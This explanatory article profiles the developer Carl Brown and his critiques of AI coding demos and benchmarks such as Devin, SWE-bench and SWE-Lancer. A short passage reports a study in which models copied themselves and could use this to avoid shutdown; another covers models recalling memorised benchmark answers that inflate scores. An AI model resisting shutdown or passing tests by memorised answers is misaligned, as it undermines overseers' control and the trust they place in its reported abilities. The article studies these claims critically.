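# Carl Brown's critique of AI company demos, benchmarks and marketing claims

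## Who is Carl Brown, and what does he object to?

Carl Brown is a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, where he examines what artificial intelligence (AI) companies say about their products, especially tools that write code. His most watched video, from 2024, disputes a film that presented Devin, a tool from the start-up Cognition, as doing freelance work from the marketplace Upwork. Brown uses AI tools himself and has praised some of them, but he objects to false or inflated claims about what they can do.

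### Career, channel and newsletter

Brown has worked as a developer for more than 37 years, at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various startups, according to Quincy Larson (2026) in *#209 The ultimate dev skill is Integration Testing*, an episode of the freeCodeCamp podcast. On his Substack page, Brown says his career began in the 1980s and describes his recent work as "trying to explain the reality of AI to people inundated by Hype".

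By autumn 2025 the channel Internet of Bugs had 53 videos and about 86,100 subscribers. The Devin video had about 540,000 views, more than twice as many as the second most viewed, which complained about AI hype after the release of ChatGPT-4o. But much of the channel is not about AI. Brown has made videos on job interviews, on where to store passwords for online services, and on how better development methods could have prevented the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm crashed Windows computers around the world. One of his first videos is titled "Software is bad, and it's been getting worse. But it's still worth doing."

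He criticizes conventions in his own trade just as harshly. In March 2025 he attacked the publicity for an AI agent called Manus, and then attacked at greater length the "twelve-factor app", a set of rules that many web developers follow. He went through the rules by number and skipped only the ninth, because he didn't object to it.

Brown's newsletter is the fullest written record of his views. His archive shows an introduction and seven issues, published from 10 February to 10 April 2025. In the introduction, Brown (2025) wrote that he did not want his channel to become a weekly reaction to the news. He planned to use the newsletter for what did not fit there: new information about subjects he had already covered, research he had cut from a script, and news that viewers kept asking him about. Much of it therefore revisits his own videos.

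### The tools and how companies present them

The products he examines are built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, including computer code. A model asked for a program that sorts a list of names will write one, but the program may not run. With a plain chatbot, the user had to test the code to find out. Coding agents, which are language models set up to carry out a programming task in several steps, now run and test the code themselves, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*. They can run commands and edit files, so when they hit an error, they can change the code and try again.

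Companies advertise these products with demos and benchmark scores. In a demo, a company shows its product doing a task, live or on video. The company picks the task and decides what the audience sees. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Brown doubts that many demos show what their narrators claim. He also doubts that a high score on coding puzzles is much evidence that a system can do a developer's job.

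### What he objects to

Brown's complaints rest on his view that language models are good at repeating what they have memorised, but bad at judgement and at anything they have seen few examples of. He applied this to code in March 2025. He expects a model to get a problem right when virtually every published answer is correct, as with the puzzles on the practice site LeetCode, but he called the result a coin flip when much of the code on the internet contains a mistake.

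Brown cited the paper *LLMs are Bug Replicators* for support. It tested models on completing bug-prone code. Of the bugs the models produced, 44.44% were identical to bugs that programmers had once made and later fixed. This figure is a share of the models' bugs and doesn't measure how often they made errors, but it fits Brown's view of a model as a program that reproduces old code, including its bugs.

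He drew a second conclusion from a report on the growth of duplicated code by GitClear, a company that measures code quality. As Brown reads it, a model asked for a function does not check whether the project already has one, but writes another "with its own new quirks". The project fills up with slightly different solutions to the same problem, and the bugs multiply. Brown admitted he was ashamed not to have thought of this before. In February 2025, he conceded that models were replacing "some lower level code writing", but he took the duplication as another example of their failure at higher-level judgement.

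Brown objects to frightening claims about AI as well as flattering ones. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. Brown pointed out that the researchers had told the models to try to copy themselves, and that programmers already call self-copying programs worms, a famous early example being the Morris worm of 1988. He wrote that a model escaping onto the internet was not among his top 100 worries about AI safety. He was far more afraid of what a malicious person, or an incompetent employee at OpenAI, could make a model do.

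The comparison with the Morris worm works better against the headline than against the paper. The worm followed a procedure its author had written, whereas the researchers reported that the models copied themselves without human help and could use the ability to avoid shutdown. Whether readers find that alarming depends on how much weight they give to the difference between following a procedure and working one out, and Brown gives it little.

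Brown also objects to the words people use to describe language models. When a journal article described "anxiety" in them, he offered a plainer explanation, that a prompt full of anxiety-related words is likely to produce a reply with more of them. In an earlier video, judging by its title, he argued that ChatGPT is too basic to "scheme" or "cheat" and that poor word choice misleads people. He is also suspicious of company announcements, many of which he thinks are written for investors and then amplified by the press.

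### What he uses the tools for

The clearest example of Brown's own use of AI is vibe coding, which means repeatedly prompting an AI to write code without reading what it writes. He mostly thinks it is "a bad idea", as he wrote in the Internet of Bugs Newsletter's *March 24th 2025* (2025). A week earlier he had said he was no fan of it for anything a person expects to run more than once. But in the same issue he called it "fantastic" for one job, the spike.

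A spike is experimental code that a programmer writes to learn how something works. For example, a developer who has to connect a project to an unfamiliar mapping service might get a quick prototype running outside the project, then carry over the useful parts and throw the rest away. Brown learned the practice from Extreme Programming, a movement for working in short, heavily tested steps.

When he prototypes with an AI, he ignores the code and keeps prompting until the prototype does what he wants. Then he dissects the code to see how it works and reproduces the relevant parts in his own project. He called this "quite a timesaver".

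Brown's praise is consistent with his general disapproval because he still reads the code, a step that vibe coding skips. He reads it once the prototype works and puts nothing into the real project until he understands it. This method requires a programmer who can take the code apart, so it is little help to someone who cannot program and wants to publish an app.

Willison, by contrast, thinks vibe coding is completely fine when a bug can hurt only the person who made the code, but not once other people use it. He would accept a small private tool that runs every day for years, while Brown would not. Brown considers upkeep as well as harm, because code that runs more than once will need repair, and somebody will then have to understand it.

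### How his view moved, 2024 to 2026

Most of Brown's video titles from early 2024 reassure programmers. In one, he promised that AI would not replace them all and added "We've heard this before." When Cognition announced Devin, he first responded with the video "No, Devin is not a Software Engineer. but it *is* really cool." In the title of his next video, he said a coding AI like Devin could never replace mid-level and senior engineers. He was openly impressed by Devin several weeks before he posted the debunking video, in which he attacked the way Cognition had presented the product.

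His largest shift came later in 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Brown published a preliminary comparison with his tests of earlier models, and then a video called "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that." The title doesn't show his reasoning, but it plainly goes against his earlier reassurances. Two videos later, he still maintained that there were programming skills AIs "cannot have", and listed them.

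In February 2025, Brown was disappointed in AI coding tools. Two groups had published negative accounts of a month spent using Devin, and he wrote that he was surprised by how poorly it was doing, which suggests he had not decided in advance that it would fail. He had thought it perfectly reasonable to expect a language model to debug real code, but he had not yet heard of one that did it very well.

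The same month, he looked at whether AI was destroying programming jobs. A chart of falling job postings had gone viral, and he asked whether postings on a single job board were representative. He compared them with several decades of employment in the whole US information sector, where the fall from 2000 to 2011 was much larger than the recent one. The sector includes many people who are not programmers, and Brown called the comparison imperfect. He was sure that AI had some effect, but attributed more of the decline to over-hiring during the pandemic.

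By April, the article closest to his own feeling was one in *MIT Technology Review*, which argued that greater use of AI makes developers' judgement more important. Unlike the early titles, this position assumes that AI will write a growing share of the code, and that developers will be valuable for deciding what the code should do and whether it is good enough.

Brown's video titles from spring and summer 2025 follow the same pattern. One is about strategies to thrive "as AIs get Better", and another is a comparison of coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, covering whether their code is any good and which would suit the viewer best. He also made videos about AI's wider effects, such as its use to deflect blame.

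Larson's interview, released on 27 February 2026, was about the "hype versus the utility" of language models and coding agents. In the show notes, Larson illustrates the hype with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who went from enthusiasm for Moltbook, a site for AI agents, to calling it "a dumpster fire" within days. For utility, the notes link to an Anthropic article on how good its model Claude 4.6 is at finding bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of odd or malformed input until something breaks. They also link to a post on the same subject by the security expert Bruce Schneier and to an older paper that had already found language models good at fuzzing.

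A year earlier, Brown had been unable to name a model that debugged well. These links are strong evidence that models are useful, but they don't overturn what he said then, because after a fault is found somebody still has to trace the cause and repair it. Other links show what had stayed the same. Brown brought up Ted Chiang's essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", which likens a language model to a compressed and slightly lossy copy of its source text. This comparison is close to Brown's own account of memorised answers.

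### How he handles his own mistakes

Early in 2025 Brown made a video about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheaply built model had startled the industry. The video drew more negative feedback than anything he had done in a while, nearly all of it about 48 seconds in which he described the model's internals. In the 17 February issue he wrote, "Mea Culpa. That was dumb of me." He said that from then on he would either leave out a system's inner workings or research them properly and add the right caveats.

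Brown planned to upload a new copy of the video without the segment and point viewers of the old one to it, because YouTube's tool for cutting a piece out of a published video no longer worked for most videos. He had begun to write up what he should have said, but held it back because he was not yet confident that he understood the subject. He had not known that OpenAI's GPT-4 was likely a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each piece of text through only some of its specialised parts, and he thanked a viewer for an article about this. He also opened an email address for corrections because he was sure he missed things in the comments under his videos.

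Brown's correction was prompt and specific, and it also shows a limit of his expertise. His decades of building and repairing software equip him to judge whether a program works. They don't make him an authority on how a language model is built, and his viewers knew more about that than he did. He withdrew only that explanation and let the rest of the video stand.

Later in 2025, Brown also published a follow-up to his video on AI doom, addressing what the follow-up's title calls a "bad study" from the comments. Larson's notes include a small correction from Brown about who wrote an article he had recommended. In March 2025 Brown recommended a paper that estimated that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, was about 70 years away with current techniques. He praised the paper's data and mathematical rigour, but admitted that it confirmed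 his existing biases and that he could not be completely impartial about it.

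## How does he check a company's demo?

Brown checks a demo by finding the task the company says its product did and comparing it with what the recording shows. His fullest example is the April 2024 video on Devin, a coding agent that Cognition sold as the "first AI software engineer". He went through Cognition's recording frame by frame, looked up the code Devin was supposed to be working on, and did the task himself.

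### What Cognition claimed

Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 with a set of short videos. Wu (2024) wrote in the launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, that the company had tried "giving Devin real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". The video beside that claim shows Devin running a computer vision model (a program that recognises things in images) and compiling a report on the results.

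Cognition advertised that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" on Upwork, according to *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* (Tangermann, 2025). Brown says the company also promised that viewers of the video would watch Devin get paid for doing work.

The Devin demo convinced some well-placed people. *On Devin*, a collection of reactions to the launch, quotes Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity. He called it the first demo of any agent that "seems to cross the threshold of what is human level and works reliably".

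To show that Devin can do an Upwork job, Cognition has to show work that the client would accept. The claim that Devin got paid needs evidence that a client hired it and handed over money, and the video shows neither. Brown called this claim "just a lie", but he found the software itself "kind of impressive" when he set the marketing aside.

### What the client wanted and what Devin did

The client was Felipe, a YouTuber who publishes as Computer Vision Engineer. He wanted to run the models in a public code repository, and his posting asked for an estimate and "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance" (a server rented from Amazon). 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out". Devin never received the request for instructions and didn't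 write any.

This was Cognition's mistake, not Devin's. The video can't show that Devin completed the job, or that it would have failed if given the whole posting. Felipe later made his own video about what Devin got wrong.

The choice of job matters too. Devansh, an AI researcher who also analysed the video, noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, so Cognition had apparently searched for a particular kind of job. 80 Level points out that companies often choose favourable examples for advertisements, but a hand-picked success is very weak evidence of how Devin would do on the next job in the list.

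Much of the video shows Devin finding and fixing errors. Brown looked for the faulty files in the client's repository and found that they weren't there. He concluded that Devin had created them and was repairing its own code, including some mistakes that a human programmer would be unlikely to make. Cognition didn't make this clear, so a viewer could easily think that Devin was fixing errors in the client's code. Programmers fix their own errors all the time, and an agent that can do so is more useful than one that can't, but this isn't evidence that Devin can find bugs in other people's code.

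Brown also found that most of Devin's work was unnecessary. The repository's README, a file that explains how to use a project, already had instructions for running the model. Although the repository was old, the instructions still worked after Brown changed one line. Felipe had been unable to get the right versions of the software to work together, so there was a real problem to fix. It called for a small repair and a clear set of steps, but Devin wrote new code instead.

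Some of this code was poor. Devin wrote its own low-level loop for reading a file, where an experienced programmer would have used the language's standard library. It also ran a command that takes the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those, which are the same five lines.

Brown needed about half an hour to do what the client had asked. Devin seems to have taken more than six hours, according to The Information's *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?* (2024), and the timestamps in Devin's chat run into the next day. The comparison is rough because the timestamps include any time Devin spent waiting, and because Brown and Devin were doing different jobs. A slow agent can also be worth having if it works unattended and its output needs little review. Still, the edited video makes Devin look quick, which is inconsistent with the timestamps.

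Cognition doesn't seem to have corrected the claim. Wu's sentence about Upwork was still in the launch post in June 2026. The company did not respond when a reporter asked for comment on a later bad review of Devin, according to The Register's *'First AI software engineer' is bad at its job* (2025).

Brown calls the promise about payment a lie. He shows that it was false as a description of the video, but it was a lie only if somebody at Cognition knew it was false, and the recording doesn't show whether anyone did. The engineer who narrates the video may not have written the text that went out with it. Still, Cognition was responsible for both, and it had plenty of time to fix the text after Brown pointed out the problem.

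### The checks behind the video

Brown has not published his method as a list. The one below is a reconstruction from the Devin video and from his newsletter:

1. Write down exactly what the company claims, including in captions and video descriptions.
2. Find the original task and compare it with the prompt the product received.
3. Open the files and work out which problems existed before the product started.
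4. Look for a simpler way to do the task, such as instructions that already exist.
5. Do the task yourself, and compare your time with the timestamps on the screen.
6. Ask who checked the result, and whether a customer accepted it or paid for it.

Most of these checks depend on what the company lets people see. Brown could check Devin's demo because the job posting and the repository were public and Cognition had left the file names and timestamps legible. Some checks also require programming skill. A viewer without it could compare the job posting with the prompt, but would struggle to tell whose bugs Devin was fixing.

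### Manus and the AI co-scientist

Brown had much less evidence to check for Manus, which launched in March 2025 as a "general AI agent". Its makers said it had solved problems on Upwork and on Fiverr, a similar marketplace. Brown observed that they were smart enough not to say the agent got paid, and that they posted no video of its work for others to examine.

He did find one video in which Manus wrote a short program to turn a data file into an Excel spreadsheet. The job would have been worth $10 in theory. To earn it, Manus would have had to bid, win the job and get the answer right, and Brown saw no attempt to check any of the answers. (He objected in the same way to headlines about AI "earning" money on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark built from freelance jobs.)

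Brown's case against Manus is weaker than his case against Devin. He showed that the claim about freelance work lacked evidence, which is a good reason not to believe it yet, but he did not show that it was false. Converting a file is a routine programming task, and Manus may well have done it correctly. Comparing a few rows of the spreadsheet with the original data could have shown whether it did, but Brown doesn't report trying this.

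His other case, from February 2025, was Google's AI co-scientist, a research tool based on the company's Gemini model. José Penadés, who leads a team at Imperial College London, had asked it about a problem his team was studying in drug-resistant bacteria. News coverage reported that the tool had cracked the problem in two days. Brown linked to an article on the critical blog Pivot to AI. According to its headline, the tool was that fast because it "had been fed the team's previous paper with the answer in it". In Internet of Bugs' *Feb 24th 2025* (2025), he listed the case under fake demos, as another example of demos that were "faked (or at the very least incredibly exaggerated)".

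Penadés had said that his team's finding was unpublished when he asked the tool the question, and that Google had told him it had no access to his computer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the blog, because the team could have kept its final result private while an earlier paper contained most of what the tool needed to reach it.

The disagreement is about how much of the answer was already in the paper. If the paper stated the mechanism, the tool only had to repeat it, and the coverage was badly misleading. If the paper supplied some of the pieces and the tool put them together, the tool did something useful, though less remarkable than solving the problem from scratch. Deciding between these would require comparing the earlier paper with the prompt and the tool's output, much as Brown compared the Upwork posting with Devin's prompt. He doesn't do this in the newsletter and bases his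 charge on the blog's headline, which is enough to raise doubt about the demo but not to call it faked.

### What he asks of companies and their audience

In the description of the Devin video, which Santo (2024) read out on his programming podcast, Changelog News, Brown wrote that Devin's performance was not surprising "given the current state of Generative AI" and that he wouldn't have bothered to debunk it for that alone. He wrote that he made the video because the company had lied, many people had "uncritically parroted the lie", and people without technical knowledge then came to believe that AI might soon replace programmers.

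His complaint is as much about the people who spread the claim as about Cognition. In the video, he asks companies to tell the truth about their products. He asks journalists, bloggers and influencers to check a claim before they repeat it and, if they can't judge it themselves, to ask someone who can or not repeat it.

Cognition would have lost little by describing the demo honestly. It could have published the full job posting next to the prompt, told viewers that Devin had written the files it was fixing, and left out the promise about pay. The video would still have shown a program setting up a computer vision model, running into errors and working through them, which was new to most viewers in early 2024.

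It is less clear how far Cognition was to blame for the fear of replacement. "We've never thought about it as replacing humans", Wu told TechCrunch in *Cognition’s Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn’t replace humans* (2026). The launch post partly supports this. In it, he called Devin a "teammate" and said that engineers would be free to work on more interesting problems. But he also called it a software engineer and headed the sign-up section "Hire Devin", so it's not surprising that readers thought companies could hire Devin instead of a person.

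Brown's item on the co-scientist falls short of what he asks of bloggers, because he passed on a serious accusation without showing that he had checked it. In his defence, he linked to the article, and the newsletter was partly a digest of links, so readers would not have mistaken the item for one of his own investigations.

### What became of Devin

Brown showed that Cognition's Upwork video did not support one of the company's claims. He couldn't measure how often Devin worked from one hand-picked recording. Someone had to give Devin a range of tasks and count how often it succeeded.

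Three data scientists at Answer.AI, a research lab, spent a month testing Devin on 20 tasks from their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reported 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. That is a success rate of 15%, or 30% if the inconclusive results count as successes. Another team might have got a different figure with its own tasks, but these results were far from those of an engineer who could take on jobs alone.

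Devin successfully moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, and needed a person's help for only a few minutes of that time. It also built a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, a project Whitaker managed entirely from his phone.

Several of the failures resemble what Brown had found. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service Railway doesn't support, and invented features that Railway doesn't have. When the team asked for a simple website theme, Devin produced one that seemed to work, but the team then noticed that the colours came from the default theme. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a check to a database program, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

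Husain and colleagues were most worried that they couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete. It would fail at a task that looked much like one it had just done well. This is a good reason to distrust a single demo, even an honest one, because a customer can't tell from one success whether Devin will succeed at a similar task.

Devin has done much better since then. In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, used it to set a public record for factoring an RSA number. RSA is a widely used encryption scheme, and an RSA number is the product of two large secret primes. The company RSA Security published a list of these numbers in 1991 as a challenge. Lu factored one with 862 bits, or 260 decimal digits, when the previous record was 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics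 chips and used otherwise idle machines. An Anthropic researcher broke the record with Claude 16 days later.

Anyone can check Lu's result without trusting Cognition, by dividing the 130-digit number he posted into the original. This makes it far stronger evidence than the Upwork video, but the division doesn't show how Lu found the number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* (2026) at first reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, after he attributed the result to "good old paper and pencil". kjfriedo's Slovak-language report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), credited AI agents in its headline.

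Lu was also an expert, who in 2019 had found a factor of a Mersenne number with more than 25 million digits. Under his direction, Devin helped do demanding engineering work that nobody had completed before. That problem was harder than Felipe's, but it didn't test whether Devin could take a stranger's job posting and deliver what the client wanted without help.

Devin has also become a large business. On 3 December 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year, up from nearly $900 million in September, and that the bank Citi had given Devin to 14,000 engineers. In *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, Shao (2026) reports that this newer product can oversee software projects for days or weeks. This doesn't make the 2024 claim about Upwork true, but it does show how little anyone could have concluded from that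 video about what Devin would become, whether they believed the video or had watched Brown debunk it.

Cognition now reports that the number of Devin's code changes merged into projects each day has risen by 95% since September. This is closer to the evidence that the Upwork video lacked, because a person or an automated process has to accept each change before it is merged, and nobody in the video accepted anything. To judge the quality of the changes, a customer would still want to know how many people had to rewrite before merging and how many caused problems afterwards.

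## What does he think a benchmark score shows?

Brown thinks a high benchmark score mostly shows that a model has seen similar problems along with their answers, and is weak evidence of whether it could do a developer's job. Benchmarks should fix the main weakness of demos, because the company doesn't choose the task and failures count as well as successes. Brown has praised two benchmarks, but he says he has "complained a lot" about the ones for code.

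He questions whether the score reflects real ability and, separately, whether that ability matters at work.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, became a standard test of AI coding. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that a programmer has already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the programmer's change, and has to produce its own change, called a patch.

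One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The programmer fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. A model has to find the right function in a large project and make an equivalent change.

The scoring program then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken something that worked before. The model doesn't see any of these tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass. A patch that fixes the login problem but locks out users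 with valid passwords should therefore score nothing, if a test covers valid logins.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which it described as more reliable in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

Brown's newsletter never mentions SWE-bench by name. He writes about "coding benchmarks", and only some of his objections apply to this one.

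### His review of SWE-Lancer

Brown's most detailed assessment is of SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI built from more than 1,400 Upwork jobs that had paid $1 million in total. In the Internet of Bugs newsletter of 24 February 2025, he called it "at least a step in the right direction" and better than any other coding benchmark he had seen.

He liked how OpenAI handled the tests for SWE-Lancer. Some earlier benchmarks could use only issues whose fixes had come with tests. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tests from the original pull request (the set of changes that a programmer submits to a project). This restricts the kind of work a benchmark can include, because vaguer problems, such as a confusing page, rarely come with a test. OpenAI hired professional programmers to write the tests, so it could also use jobs that had none.

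The jobs all came from one company, Expensify, and seemed to use the same web technology. Brown noted that they weren't representative of the profession, but he didn't fault the benchmark for this.

He was more critical of what the model received at the start. A freelancer often has to ask the client which screen they mean, or whether the current behaviour is deliberate. Brown wrote that anything the original programmer had learned by asking "was just handed to the LLM as part of the prompt". He considered this the most important difference between the benchmark and a consultant's work.

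SWE-bench has nearly the opposite problem. One task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the task description covers only one of them while the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the others. A model taking either benchmark can't ask what else the client wants, as a freelancer could, so the score doesn't show whether it would have known to ask.

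Brown also saw "a big miss" in the scoring, because he couldn't find any tests that checked whether the AI had broken something else while making its change. This objection does not apply to SWE-bench, which has regression tests for that purpose, and it applies only partly to SWE-Lancer. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer paper describes end-to-end tests, which operate the application as a user would. A test that has to log in and open a chat will fail if the patch has broken the login screen. But it won't detect damage to a page it doesn't open, so a full set of regression tests would still be useful.

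### Why no model "earned" money

SWE-Lancer scores models in dollars. If a client paid a programmer $1,000 for a job and the model passes the tests for that job, its score rises by $1,000. This led to headlines about AI "earning $400,000 on Upwork". Brown accepted price as a measure of difficulty but objected to the word "earning", as he had with Devin's Upwork video.

Brown was right to object. Nobody hired the models, and the clients already had working code from the people they had paid. The models didn't bid for the jobs or discuss them with anyone. A freelancer's fee also has to cover the hours spent on unsuccessful proposals, so even passing every test would not have shown that a model could make a living on Upwork.

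Brown went slightly too far when he wrote that SWE-Lancer was "just the code part". The benchmark also has management tasks, in which the model chooses between freelancers' proposals and gets credit for picking the one the real manager picked. This tests some judgement, although the model doesn't have to write a proposal or deal with the freelancers.

### Memorised answers

Brown expected SWE-Lancer to be useful for only a short time. Expensify's repositories are public, and he thought it was "only a matter of time" before models memorised the issues and the patches. This problem is called contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. It is hard to avoid when a benchmark consists of old issues from public projects, because the projects also publish the fixes and AI companies train on public code.

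A year later, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both from a task's ID alone, including the line numbers of the change. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 wrote out the two-line fix when given a fragment of the Django login issue.

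A model may have memorized an answer without needing it, but OpenAI also had evidence that memorization was raising scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1.

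This supports Brown's suspicion, but OpenAI gave no figure for how much of the score came from memory. It also found a fault that Brown had not raised, which makes models look worse than they are. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never gave, so a correct fix with another name would fail.

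That comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. At that level, a few more points could easily come from better recall of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page.

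### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even without contamination, passing the tests is easier than satisfying the people responsible for a project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and either accepted each one or asked for changes. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

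The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so METR used 68% as its standard. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR counted this as 50% of the human rate.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the automatic tests did. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to solve the problem, or broke other code despite passing the regression tests. Regression tests can catch only the kinds of damage somebody thought to test for, so Brown's worry about breakage is reasonable even for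 a benchmark that checks for it.

METR cautioned that the comparison doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thought better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models.

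The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they would normally have, and some could have recognised the old human patches. But METR made things easier for the models in one respect, by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The study is good evidence that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that a model could handle 60% of a project's issues on its own. (METR used mostly Anthropic models because they had led the benchmark for most of its history. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to drop it, but its evidence included embarrassing transcripts from its own model.)

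### The top-ranked competitive programmer

Brown was much less successful with another kind of benchmark, competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated puzzles under a time limit. In February 2025, he responded to a video in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ranked the company's models against human contestants. Altman said that the first reasoning model had been about the millionth best in the world, o3 was 175th, and an internal model was around 50th. He thought OpenAI might reach number one by the end of the year.

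Brown wrote "Holy crap, what garbage" and described the ranking as a score on an "arbitrary benchmark that it was pre-trained on", which he said nobody had shown to correlate with business value. He suggested that by the end of the year the model might be able to look up answers in its storage faster than a person could write the program. He added that solving "stupid coding puzzle problems doesn't make a good developer".

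In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Altman's forecast was about a world ranking of individuals, not a contest between student teams, but the result was close enough that his forecast no longer looks like garbage.

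The result is also strong evidence that Brown was wrong to explain the scores as retrieval. The organisers write new problems for the contest, so the system had no published solutions to look up. It had presumably learned from thousands of older puzzles, as the students had, but it still had to work out which techniques applied and combine them in a correct program.

The ICPC result does little to settle his separate doubt about relevance. A contest problem specifies exactly what the program should do, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Developers spend much of their time finding out what people want and changing old code without breaking it. A system could be the best at contest problems and still write patches that a maintainer would reject.

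### ARC-AGI-2

In the Internet of Bugs newsletter of 24 March 2025, Brown welcomed ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize organisation, as a better measure of whether AIs were "actually reasoning" or were "just fancy autocompletes". A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair following the same hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Brown reasoned that, unlike LeetCode problems or school exams, such puzzles rarely appear online with their answers, so they would test understanding rather than memory.

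At the time, language models on their own scored 0%, and systems that reason at length before answering scored less than 10%. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Brown wrote that these results matched what he was seeing.

Less than a year later, in February 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, and ARC Prize verified the result. Brown treated the low scores of 2025 as evidence about reasoning, so he should also count a score this high as evidence that the model was doing more than repeating what it had memorised. Companies did have time to train their models on similar puzzles, some of which ARC Prize publishes for practice. That training might make the score a poor guide to other unfamiliar problems, but it would not supply the answers to puzzles the model had never seen.

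### Longer tasks and office work

METR's main measure of progress resembles a developer's work more than a contest puzzle does. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and find the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this length, which it calls the "time horizon", doubling every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

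This weakens Brown's case about relevance as well. If models had improved only at puzzles, the length of the tasks they can complete would not have kept growing. The gains are less convincing on tasks where a program can't check the answer. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

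Even in software and research, a time horizon may not apply to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a stronger criticism of people who extrapolate from METR's chart than of METR, which measured how models did on its own tasks.

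Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them some of its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%. They attributed the gap between benchmarks and real work partly to developers training models specifically for benchmarks and to a preference for tasks that are easy to grade. Brown had made similar complaints about coding benchmarks.

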